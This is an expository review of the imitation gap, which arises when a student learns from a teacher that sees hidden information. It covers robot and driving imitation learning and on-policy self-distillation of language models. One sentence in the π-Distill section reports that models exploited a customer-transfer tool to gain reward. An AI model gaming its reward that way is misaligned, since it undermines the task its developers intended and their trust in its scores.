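Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. The reward is 1 for opening the right door and -1 for opening the wrong one, and looking behind the doors first reduces the reward by 0.1. The teacher already knows where the prize is, so it opens the right door immediately and earns 1. To the student, the doors look the same every time, and the teacher opens each of them half the time. The student therefore learns to pick a door at random, which earns 0 on average, although it would earn 0.9 if it looked first.

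The student's probabilities correctly forecast where the prize is, but the best response to that uncertainty is to look. Because the teacher never looks, more demonstrations would not teach the student to do so. They would only bring its probabilities closer to one half. Copying can also lead the student to make poor use of what it knows. If the prize is behind the left door 80% of the time, the student opens the left door 80% of the time and earns 0.36 on average. Always opening the left door would earn 0.6, and looking first would still earn 0.9.

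In *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs*, Warrington, Lavington and colleagues (2020) measured such losses in two small simulated worlds. Each move lost 2 points, reaching the goal gained 20 and hitting a hazard lost 100. In one world, the teacher crossed a frozen lake and avoided a patch of weak ice that the student couldn't see. The student learned to cross the lake too and averaged −26.6, when walking around the lake would have scored 4. In the other, the student could press a button to find out where the goal was. The teacher already knew where the goal was and never needed the button, so the student didn't learn to press it and averaged −54 instead of a possible 2.

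A student can perform worse when its teacher sees even slightly more than it does. Weihs and colleagues varied how far the teacher could see in a grid world where the student had to find a hidden goal. Students did nearly as well as possible when the teacher's range matched their own, and much worse when it was even a little longer.

### When the teacher's actions reveal its evidence

When the teacher demonstrates a sequence of actions, its earlier actions can reveal evidence that the student could not infer from x when it had only single labels. Suppose the two doors are at opposite ends of a corridor, and x includes the steps taken so far. After the teacher's first step to the left, the student can predict all the remaining steps, so it gets nearly every action right on the demonstrations. When it acts alone, it chooses its first step at random and then confidently continues in that direction.

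Mistakes can become predictable in the same way. Suppose the teacher relies on a note about the prize's location that is right 80% of the time. On the first step, the student can't predict the note, so the teacher's mistakes are noise the student can't fit. After a step to the left, the teacher always continues left, although the prize is there only 80% of the time. The student can now infer the note from the history in x, so the mistakes in the other 20% of cases become inherited error.

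*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies when a student can use its history to discover what the teacher knows. In the simplest test, one of five levers is correct for a whole episode. The teacher knows which one and usually pulls it. After each pull, the student gets a noisy signal of whether that lever was correct, so it could find the right one by trial and error. But under many settings, a student that learned from recorded demonstrations pulled a random lever and kept pulling it, even after 2,000 steps, and was right one time in five. Swamy and colleagues call this *latching* and cite earlier reports of self-driving systems that repeated their last steering, braking or acceleration command.

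The student latches because it misreads its own past actions. Let c be the correct lever. After a series of pulls and signals, the two ways of learning lead to different beliefs about c:

- from recorded demonstrations: P(c) × the product over steps of P(teacher makes this pull | c) × P(signal | pull, c)
- from the student's own trials: P(c) × the product over steps of P(signal | pull, c)

In the demonstrations, a pull is evidence about c because the teacher made it. When the student acts, its first pull is a guess, so it provides no such evidence.

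With two levers, suppose the teacher is right 90% of the time and the signal is right 60% of the time. The student pulls lever A at random and the signal is negative. The student should now put the odds that A is right at 0.4 to 0.6, a probability of 40%. If it treats its own pull as the teacher's, it multiplies these odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9 and arrives at 86%. It will then probably pull A again and count that pull as further evidence. If the signal were right 95% of the time, the same mistake would put A at only 32%, and the student would probably switch. This fits the sharp thresholds that Swamy and colleagues found, where a small change in either error rate decided whether the student ever matched its teacher. It also explains why demonstrations from a less accurate teacher were safer, since the student then treats each pull as weaker evidence.

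*DAgger* (dataset aggregation) avoids the misreading by training on the student's own trials. The student acts, the teacher gives the action it would have taken in each situation the student reached, and the student trains on the teacher's actions. The past actions in x are now the student's, so they provide no evidence about z, and the student has to rely on the signals. In the lever test, a student that learned from its own trials matched the teacher wherever the signals carried any information.

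Swamy and colleagues prove a more general version for hidden contexts that stay fixed during an episode and that the history eventually reveals. In the long run, the student's average loss per step compared with the teacher is at most:

- with DAgger: H × its remaining error per step, where H limits the cost of recovering from one mistake
- with recorded demonstrations: the sum of its errors over all steps

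Early mistakes stop mattering under DAgger once the student has identified the context, but with recorded demonstrations they can matter forever. Swamy and colleagues construct problems in which this worst-case loss occurs. They also had two simulated robots learn to run at a speed that only the teacher knew. Giving the student its last five steps made behavioral cloning worse on average, while DAgger did not decline sharply and eventually predicted the teacher's actions better. They ran each method only four times.

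DAgger does not solve the original door problem. A wrong guess ends the episode, so the student cannot recover. For every query from the student, the teacher's recommended action is to open a door, never to look.

A lasting disturbance can also make the teacher's noise predictable. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (2022), from the same group, addresses this problem. Suppose a helmsman tries to bring a boat all the way back to a line at every step, and a hidden wind adds the same push u to two recorded movements in a row. The first push leaves the boat u off the line. The helmsman then corrects by −u, but the wind adds u again, so the recorded movement is zero. The student sees a boat off course and no correction, and learns not to correct. If the second push were unrelated to the first, the recorded movements would average −u and the student would learn the right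 response. In this example, more recordings help only if the pushes are independent.

### Using rewards where copying fails

If the developers can score the student's behavior during training, reinforcement learning can use those scores to teach it actions that the teacher never demonstrated. This is often slow, because the student has to find a good action by chance before it can learn from it. Training the student to copy the teacher before starting reinforcement learning can make good actions harder to find.

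Weihs and colleagues show why with a game of several doors. One door always has a reward of 1 behind it but requires a long code, which the student can learn only by trial and error. Of the other doors, one has a reward of 2 and the rest have −2, and only the teacher knows which one has the 2. With four doors, a student that copies the teacher picks at random among the other three and averages −0.67. To improve, it has to unlearn this habit and then enter the whole code by luck.

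Their method, ADVISOR, decides in each situation whether to copy or to use rewards:

loss = w × imitation loss + (1 − w) × reward loss, with w = e^(−αd)

An extra part of the network predicts the teacher's action from x alone, and d measures how far this prediction is from what the teacher does. In the prize example, before the student looks, this part gives each door a probability of one half while the teacher is certain, so d is log 2, or about 0.69. If α is 4, w is 1/16, so the student learns almost entirely from rewards, which can teach it to look. After it looks, the teacher's action is predictable, so w rises to 1 and the student learns by copying the teacher.

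In the game with the code, ADVISOR scored 1, the best possible. Reinforcement learning alone scored 0, the best pure imitation method scored −0.59, and the best combination of the two without ADVISOR's switch scored −0.17. Weihs and colleagues designed that game to show the problem, so their tests in realistic simulated homes are more informative. When the task was to reach a given position, ADVISOR succeeded 88.2% of the time, compared with 79.0% for reinforcement learning and 76.7% for imitation. When the task was to find a type of object, ADVISOR was ahead early in training, but reinforcement learning finished with a slightly higher success rate (31.6% against 29.9%).

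ADVISOR also worked when the teacher gave random instructions near the goal, scoring 0.94 on one task against 0.02 for pure imitation. The student could not predict the random instructions, so w fell and the student stopped copying them. But if the teacher made a consistent mistake that the student could predict perfectly from x, ADVISOR would give that mistake full weight.

Warrington and colleagues change the teacher instead. In their method, A2D, the student acts and copies the teacher as in DAgger, but training also adjusts the teacher to increase the reward the student earns by copying it. In the prize example, the teacher would learn to look before opening a door, even though it already has the answer, because the student can copy that. In the two grid worlds, A2D was the only method they tried that reliably and efficiently found the best policy given what the student can see.

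A2D requires a teacher that training can modify. *Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability* (2022) points out that A2D also has to wait until its teacher has learned enough to be useful, and that ADVISOR has to wait for its extra predictor. A human teacher can sometimes adapt on request, as A2D's teacher does through training. For example, a radiologist might agree to label only what the film shows.

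A third option is to use z to judge the student's actions instead of giving the student actions to copy. *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017) gives the full state of the simulation to a *critic*, a network that estimates how good each action was, while the policy receives only images. The same paper also tested a policy that imitated an expert with access to the full state, which learned faster at first but leveled off at a lower score. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) gives its critic data from extra sensors that the robot will not have when it is deployed.

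### Learning to look without a reward

Sometimes the developers have demonstrations but no way to score the student. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) starts from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers from a teacher's behavior what rewards it was pursuing. If the teacher always goes to the prize, its behavior shows that the prize is worth having, but not what penalty, if any, looking carries, since the teacher never looks. The inferred rewards may therefore penalize looking, along with any other action missing from the demonstrations.

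Their method therefore asks the developers for an estimate of that cost. It works in three steps:

1. Infer the rewards from the demonstrations, allowing for the teacher's hidden evidence.
2. Replace the inferred reward for looking with k times the highest possible reward, where k expresses the developers' estimate.
3. Compute the policy that earns the most on average, given the student's uncertainty about both the rewards and the hidden evidence.

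The researchers tested it on a problem much like the two doors, with gold worth 10 behind one and a tiger worth −100 behind the other. Listening for the tiger reduces the reward by 1. If listening always reveals the right door, a student that listens earns 9 and an imitator averages −45, ignoring the small discount for delay. In the experiments, the student listened more and found the gold more often as k approached 1. At k = 1, listening was worth as much as finding the gold, so the student never stopped listening. In a larger maze, middle values of k led to about as much exploration as a reward the researchers wrote by hand.

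The developers have to specify where the student can gather information and roughly what it gives up by doing so, because the method does not discover information-gathering on its own. Vuorio and colleagues also gave the student the correct rule for updating its beliefs, which a real system would have to learn.

### When copying a privileged teacher works

In *Learning by Cheating* (2019), a well-known success by Dian Chen and colleagues, the student drove in a simulator using camera images. It learned by imitating a teacher that had perfect information about the surroundings. According to *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026), this worked significantly better than learning from the raw sensors alone.

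*To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) attributes such successes to separating "learning to see" from "learning to act". The teacher can learn to drive without interpreting images, and the student can then learn to interpret images while the teacher supplies the right action for each one. This works if the camera shows most of what the teacher knows, so that z is largely predictable from x. In the distillation simulations of Lopez-Paz and colleagues, the student also gained most when z could be computed from x.

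Song and colleagues studied a student whose observations each identify the true situation except with a small probability δ. If the situation changes predictably, earlier observations remain useful and the student's uncertainty soon disappears. A student that uses its whole history to copy the teacher then loses only an amount proportional to δ, however long the task lasts. If the situation changes randomly, old observations lose their value. In the worst case, the student's behavior then departs from the teacher's by an amount that grows with δ times the number of steps, up to a limit. Reinforcement learning can still do well, because it trains the student to respond as well as possible to the uncertainty rather than to match the teacher.

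Their experiments with simulated walking robots fit this account. Without random noise, DAgger gave the best results on all three tasks and learned faster than reinforcement learning. When the researchers added random noise to the motors, reinforcement learning performed better at the higher noise levels.

They also found that the best teacher for the task was not always the best one to copy. With motor noise of 0.2, students did better with some teachers that had trained under stronger noise. The improvement was substantial for a humanoid robot and modest for a robot dog. Song and colleagues attribute this to such teachers acting similarly in similar situations, so the student loses less when it can't tell those situations apart. They did not study tasks in which the student must look for information, so their results do not extend to the two doors.

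### Evidence from driving

Human drivers hear horns and make eye contact with pedestrians, while a self-driving car has only its sensors. In *IGDrivSim*, Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues (2024) used recordings of real traffic to test whether this difference matters. They first isolated the effect in a simulated maze. A student with a narrow view failed to learn the best policy from a teacher that always saw the goal, but quickly learned it from a teacher with the same narrow view.

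For the driving test, they trained students on 152,808 short recordings and restricted what most of them could see. One version of each student only copied the human driver. The other also learned from a penalty for every moment it spent off the road or in a collision. These are the percentages of test scenarios in which the car left the road or hit something at least once:

| Student's view | Off-road, copying only | Off-road, with penalties | Collision, copying only | Collision, with penalties |
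|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything recorded | 7.78 | 6.69 | 22.24 | 21.17 |
| Noisy position | 8.73 | 7.25 | 22.26 | 20.94 |
| Vehicles hidden 70% of the time | 7.96 | 6.85 | 23.00 | 21.70 |
| 6-meter circle | 5.73 | 4.49 | 23.47 | 22.73 |
| 4-meter circle | 7.18 | 4.28 | 24.30 | 24.25 |
| 4-meter cone | 8.34 | 7.00 | 25.16 | 24.65 |

The penalties helped in every row, but this doesn't show that the imitation gap caused the failures, because they also helped the student that saw everything in the recordings. Training directly against crashes could reduce them for other reasons. Grislain and colleagues reply that even this student lacks some of what a human driver perceives. But a wider gap did not always make copying worse, since the student with the 6-meter view left the road less often than the one with the full view.

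The student with the cone-shaped view provides better evidence. Training with penalties reduced the share of time it spent in collisions from 5.73% to 3.70% and made its path differ more from the human driver's. It did better by departing from the demonstrations, as the theory predicts for a student that sees much less than its teacher. Students trained with penalties also braked hard when a road edge or another car came into view, while the human drivers had seen these earlier and slowed down smoothly.

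The driving test doesn't include the most useful comparison from the maze test, which was with a teacher that had the same view as the student. To make that comparison, researchers would have to record people who had only the car's sensor data to guide them as they drove.

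## What happens when a language model learns from a teacher that sees the answer?

A chatbot can follow a page of instructions in its prompt, but its developers have to include that page with every question. *Context distillation* removes this need. The developers collect the model's answers with the page in the prompt, then train the same model to give those answers without it. The page is the privileged information, and the teacher is the same model as the student, but with the page in its prompt. Askell and colleagues at Anthropic described the technique in 2021.

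The page in that example is the same for every question. In 2026 many researchers turned to hidden context that changes with the question, such as the worked solution to a math problem. In *on-policy self-distillation* (OPSD), the student writes an attempt, and a copy of the same model, which is given the solution, scores every token (a word or piece of a word) in it. "On-policy" means that the student trains on its own attempts, as in DAgger. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) attributes the method's popularity partly to not needing a larger model as the teacher, and partly to giving a score for every token, whereas reinforcement learning usually gives one score for a whole attempt.

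### One training step

Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of this research up to August 2026, describe a training step as Zhao and colleagues introduced it that January:

1. The student reads a problem x and writes an attempt of up to 1,024 tokens.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, reads x, the solution z and the student's attempt. It writes nothing. At each position in the attempt, it gives a probability to every possible next token.
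3. The algorithm compares these probabilities, q, with the student's own, p.
4. Training adjusts the student to reduce the difference.

The loss is

average over positions of Σₐ min( q(a) log[q(a)/p(a)], τ )

where a runs over the possible tokens and τ is a cap on each token's contribution. Without the cap, the sum is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and training moves the student's score for each token in proportion to q(a) − p(a). Suppose the attempt has reached "3 × 4 =", and the student gives 40% to 12, 50% to 7 and 10% to 14. The teacher gives them 95%, 1% and 4%. The push on the score for 12 is then +0.55, while 7 gets −0.49 and 14 gets −0.06.

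The cap is meant to keep a few tokens from dominating the loss, but Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) prove in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* that it reverses the push on any token whose term exceeds it. In the example, the term for 12 is 0.82. A cap of 0.05 makes that term a constant, and the push on the correct answer changes from +0.55 to −0.02. They also found that clipping at this cap removed at least 94% of the positive part of the loss. The loss OPSD uses in practice therefore differs from the one described in the theory below.

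Zhao and colleagues reported that OPSD matched or beat a standard reinforcement learning method while generating far less text. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, a small model's accuracy rose from 36.7% to 43.9%. Robert and Qader point out that 43.9% was the best score during training and that the final score was 41.1%. The test has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three percentage points.

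### The limit on what the student can learn

Let s be everything the student has at one position, meaning the problem and its attempt so far. Different hidden contexts z can accompany the same s, and the teacher's prediction q(a | s, z) varies with them. As with the labels in earlier sections, training with forward KL leads the student to their average, m. The expected divergence splits into two parts:

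E[KL(q‖p)] = E[KL(q‖m)] + KL(m‖p)

The last term is zero when p = m. Changing the student cannot remove the remaining loss, E[KL(q‖m)]. Hossain and colleagues prove that this loss equals I(a; z | s), the conditional mutual information between the teacher's next token and the hidden context.

Some developers reverse the divergence. The expected loss is then

E[KL(p‖q)] = KL(p‖g) − log Z, where g(a) = exp(E[log q(a | s, z)]) / Z

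and Z makes the probabilities in g add up to 1. The best student is now g, a normalized geometric mean of the teachers. A geometric mean is small when any of its factors is close to zero, so g favors tokens that the teacher finds acceptable in every context.

Suppose a user asks when a shipment arrived, and nothing in the question gives the date. The teacher has the delivery record, which lists May for half of such questions and June for the other half.

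| | "May" | "June" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher with a May record | 90% | 1% | 9% |
| Teacher with a June record | 1% | 90% | 9% |
| Best student, forward KL | 45.5% | 45.5% | 9% |
| Best student, reverse KL | 34% | 34% | 32% |

The forward-KL student names a month 91% of the time and is right in half of those cases. It correctly assigns May and June equal probability, but the user sees only one answer, worded as confidently as the teacher's. The remaining loss is 0.83 bits, most of the 1 bit needed to distinguish May from June.

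Reverse KL makes "I don't know" more common because neither record rules it out. This works only if the informed teacher sometimes expresses doubt. If the teacher says "I don't know" 0.1% of the time and gives the wrong month 1% of the time, the reverse-KL student says "I don't know" only 0.5% of the time. This is the imitation gap in text, since a teacher that has the record seldom shows the student how to respond without one.

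Reverse KL is better known for making a student settle on one of the teacher's preferred answers. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) illustrates this with a student that can produce only a single bell curve and a teacher whose distribution has two peaks. But a language model can assign any probabilities to its next token, so the geometric mean is the right description at a single position, although a network with limited capacity may not reach it.

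Unlike the shipment question, a math problem normally determines its own answer. A student with unlimited computing power would lose nothing by not seeing the solution, but for a student that cannot yet solve the problem, the solution works much like the delivery record. Hossain and colleagues measured the solution's effect by cutting off a 1.7-billion-parameter model's attempts partway and letting the model continue with or without it. When the original attempt had failed, the model reached the right answer 37% of the time alone, 77% with the solution, and 32% with an unrelated solution. When the original attempt had succeeded, the solution raised the success rate only from 95% to 99%.

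### Rules that apply everywhere and facts about one case

If z is the same for every input, as in context distillation of a fixed page of instructions, I(a; z | s) is zero and a flexible enough student can match its teacher exactly. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (Koyluoglu, 2026) cites a study in which OPSD worked when the privileged information was a rule shared across inputs and failed when it was specific to one input, such as the answer to a problem.

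Koyluoglu's own experiments show a similar difference. A small model learned to write advice for an agent whose weights stayed fixed. The small model had only the task, while its teacher had the correct answers and records of the agent's earlier runs. The baseline was to rerun the agent on each task with whichever strategy had worked best before.

In a shopping simulation, the most useful advice repeated sizes and colors from the customer's request. The small model's advice raised the score by 8.2 points, compared with 6.5 for the best earlier strategy. In a test on database queries, the most useful advice named tables and columns that the small model could not see. Its advice raised the score by only 3.1 points, compared with 11.3 for the best earlier strategy.

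### Learning from an expert's actions

Companies that sell access to strong models often hide the models' reasoning and show only their actions. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues used such actions as privileged information in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (February 2026). They collected successful runs from a strong model, DeepSeek-chat-v3.1, and gave the teacher either the run's tool calls with their inputs, the names of the tools alone, or a hint that the model in training had written after reading the run.

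Their method, π-Distill, uses one network as both teacher and student, with z in the prompt only when it acts as the teacher. It maximizes a weighted sum, α·J_teacher + (1 − α)·J_student:

- J_teacher = E[R] − β·KL(q‖p)
- J_student = E[(p/q)·R] − β·KL(q‖p)

Here R is the reward for completing the task, q and p are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to an attempt, and the averages are over the teacher's attempts. Training treats p as fixed in J_teacher and q as fixed in J_student. The penalty in J_teacher discourages the teacher from solving tasks in ways to which the student gives low probability. A2D also trained its teacher to be easier to copy.

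Penaloza and colleagues trained on 500 customer-service tasks from a simulated shop and tested on 115 others, plus 50 from a simulated airline. They also trained on 45 tasks from a travel-planning benchmark and tested on 180. π-Distill beat the usual method of fine-tuning on the expert's runs and then applying reinforcement learning, even when that method had the expert's full reasoning. This held for three models from two families. A version of OPSD with an added reward also beat the usual method in some cases.

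This is good evidence that a student can benefit from hidden actions, but it doesn't show how much imitation alone contributed, because both methods also rewarded the model for completing tasks. The hidden actions were also partly predictable, since an agent that has to look up an order can often work out from the conversation which tool to call next. The scores can't be compared with other published scores, because the researchers replaced the simulated customer and removed a tool for transferring customers to human staff, which models had exploited to gain reward.

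### Does seeing the solution make a better math teacher?

Robert and Qader cite a less favorable result, a drop of up to 17% for *thinking models*, which write a long deliberation before they answer. The figure comes from Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*. They trained five thinking models with OPSD, giving the teacher full solutions, and tested them on three competitions of 30 problems each. These are average accuracies over 16 attempts per problem:

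| Model | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% | −17% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% | −10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% | −9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% | −5% |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% | −1% |

The 17% loss is for the worst-affected model and amounts to 6.4 percentage points. The contrast with instruction-tuned models, which answer without long deliberation, is weaker than the review suggests. After training on Countdown, a number puzzle, two instruction-tuned models each gained 0.6 points. Of the two thinking models trained the same way, one lost 1.1 points and the other gained 1.6.

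A control experiment gives stronger evidence that showing the teacher the solution did harm. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose from 37.2% to 39.2% when it learned from a larger model given only the problem, but fell to 35.0% when the larger model was also given the solution. Both runs limited training attempts to 4,096 tokens, so that limit alone cannot explain the loss.

In September, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, varied the teacher's context across five models, three of them thinking models. They measured the change in average accuracy, in percentage points, for two limits on the length of training attempts:

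| Teacher's context | Up to 256 tokens | Up to 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | +0.9 | −1.0 |
| Solution to an unrelated problem | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Correct answer only | −3.7 | −5.0 |

Giving the teacher more information did not always raise the student's accuracy. Qwen3-1.7B scored 35.3% when the teacher saw only the solution and 30.8% when it also saw a detailed chain of reasoning. Whether the teacher's answer was correct made little difference. In a separate test on problems with whole-number answers, the same model rose from 34.0% before training to 39.9% with correct answers and to between 40.8% and 42.2% with wrong ones. OLMo-3-7B-Think fell from 63.5% to between 57% and 59%, whether the answers were correct or wrong.

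Kaur and colleagues found that the bare answer did less damage than the full solution, whereas Li and colleagues found that it did the most. Kaur and colleagues used longer training attempts, a different divergence and some different models, and neither study shows which difference explains the conflicting results.

Some reported gains may come from the teacher's style of reasoning. Qwen3 models can think at length or answer directly. Li and colleagues had students answer directly during training while their teachers used the thinking mode. The students' accuracy in thinking mode rose from 53.5% to 56.2% when the teachers saw the solution, and to 55.4% when they didn't. Hossain and colleagues likewise attributed 55% of the difference between teacher and student in their 1.7-billion-parameter model to the thinking mode, and 30% to the content of the solution. That may be why their students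 of this size gained three points from OPSD while Kaur and colleagues' students of the same size lost six.

The benefit also shrank as models grew in Hossain and colleagues' experiments, from 3.05 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 1.98 at 4 billion and 0.14 at 8 billion. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) tested the teacher's judgment more directly, by letting it choose how to continue after a mistake. Compared with letting the student choose, this raised the success rate by 5.7 points for the smallest model and 0.7 for the middle one, and lowered it by 1.2 for the largest. Only the first gain was reliable. Larger models can solve more of these problems unaided, so showing the teacher the solution helps them less.

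### Why students stop checking their work

A teacher with the solution has little reason to write "wait" or "maybe", just as the teacher that knew where the prize was had no reason to look behind the doors. Robert and Qader describe the signal at each token as

log[ q(a | s, z) / q(a | s) ]

which is positive for tokens that the solution makes more likely and negative for those it makes less likely. If the teacher's predictions without z equal its average over contexts, the mean of this quantity is the mutual information in the derivation above. So the part of the teacher's signal that the student cannot match is also the part that discourages doubt.

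Kaur and colleagues found this pattern in the training signal. In one attempt that reached the right answer, the informed teacher gave the word "but" a probability about 300,000 times lower than the student did. Access to the solution also cut the typical share of positions with several plausible next steps from about 8% to 3.5%. Before training, the student wrote "wait" 3.9 times per 1,000 tokens. That rate fell to 2.5 after training with the informed larger model, compared with 3.8 after training with the uninformed teacher.

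Training affected accuracy mainly when the models were allowed long answers. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as before or better. With a limit of 32,000 tokens or more, they matched their earlier scores or fell below them, and their answers were much shorter than before.

These tests support the idea that hidden solutions discourage deliberation, but Kaur and colleagues say the tests do not establish that this caused the drop in accuracy. The changes in the self-distilled models were also small, with backtracking words falling only from 6.45 to 6.29 per 1,000 tokens. More recent versions of OPSD skip the training signal on deliberation words to keep training stable, which fits the explanation. But when Li and colleagues selected tokens by their loss or by the model's uncertainty, neither rule helped consistently across models.

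OPSD can also narrow the range of solutions a model finds, even when its average accuracy improves. Robert and Qader report that self-distillation raised one model's average from 71.9% to 73.4%, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%.

### Changing the attempts or the hint

Hossain and colleagues' remedy, OASIS, is to train only on attempts that reach the right answer, where the teacher depends least on z. The teacher's context is another of the student's attempts, usually a failed one. OASIS improved on the untrained models by 3.2 to 3.8 points at all three sizes and beat OPSD by 3.05 points at the largest. It has to generate many more attempts, and it uses the correct final answers to choose among them.

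Another study in Robert and Qader's review concluded nearly the opposite, that distillation helps mainly on failed attempts. It measured whether each token's training signal pointed toward success, while Hossain and colleagues measured accuracy after training. A signal can point toward success even when the student cannot reproduce what it favors.

Other researchers change what the teacher sees. In one comparison that Robert and Qader report, showing the teacher a critique that rewrote only the student's wrong steps beat showing it the full solution by 5.3 points. In another, with a stronger model as the teacher, students scored 71.3% when the teacher had step-by-step hints, 63.0% when it had nothing extra and 59.5% when it had the final answer.

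Robert and Qader conclude that privileged information helps only if the student can reconstruct it at test time. This fits the shopping and database experiments but doesn't hold in general. In the linear model of privileged features distillation, the privileged features z were unrelated to the student's input x but still helped, because they let the teacher remove noise from the labels.

*Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared 16 kinds of privileged information on three benchmarks for agents. How much the information helped the teacher did not reliably predict how much the student would gain, as with the clicks and shopping carts at Amazon. A better predictor was whether the information changed the model's predictions more at steps that contained a mistake than at other steps. Developers can check this before training.

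### Facts the writer knows and the model does not

People who write training answers also have evidence that the model lacks. Someone who answers a question about an obscure composer's birthplace may have looked it up, but the model has only the question and what it learned in earlier training.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on factual questions and varied the share whose answers it did not already know. The model learned the unfamiliar facts more slowly than the familiar ones. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to questions about other facts, including some it had answered correctly before. Stopping training early avoided most of the damage, because the model had not yet learned most of the unfamiliar facts.

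A model that memorizes one composer's birthplace can't use that fact to answer a question about another composer, but it can carry over the habit of naming a town when it has no evidence for one. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that models' answers to unfamiliar questions resembled the training answers to unfamiliar examples. Changing those training answers to "I don't know" made the models more likely to respond that way.

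Later work focused on scoring rather than labels. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most tests encourage guessing because they give no credit for "I don't know". In the shipment example, naming a month earns half a point on average and admitting ignorance earns nothing, so a model trained by reinforcement learning on that score would keep naming a month. Admitting ignorance would score better only if a wrong answer lost more points than a right one earned.

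### Missing evidence and wrong evidence

In the shipment example, the student named the wrong month almost half the time even though every delivery record was correct, so checking the labels more carefully would not help. The student needs either access to the records or training answers of "I don't know" for questions that give no date.

Now suppose a random 20% of the records are wrong. If the question gives no clue to the month, the wrong records don't harm the student further. But suppose the question includes a receipt showing that the shipment arrived in June, and the teacher follows its record anyway. A classifier would still choose the likelier answer, June, but a language model usually samples its words, so a student trained with forward KL outputs "May" about one time in five. If the wrong records all come from one supplier that the question names, they become inherited error.

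The experiments with wrong math answers do not test this danger well. They show that a wrong answer in the teacher's prompt can do little harm, but Li and colleagues found that bare answers changed the teacher's predictions very little. A teacher that relies heavily on a wrong record would pass on more of the record's mistakes.

Developers can test whether a student's errors come from missing evidence or wrong evidence by giving it the teacher's evidence at test time and comparing its answers with independently verified ones. If the student was only missing evidence, most of its errors should disappear. If the evidence is wrong, the student will agree with its teacher more often without becoming more accurate.
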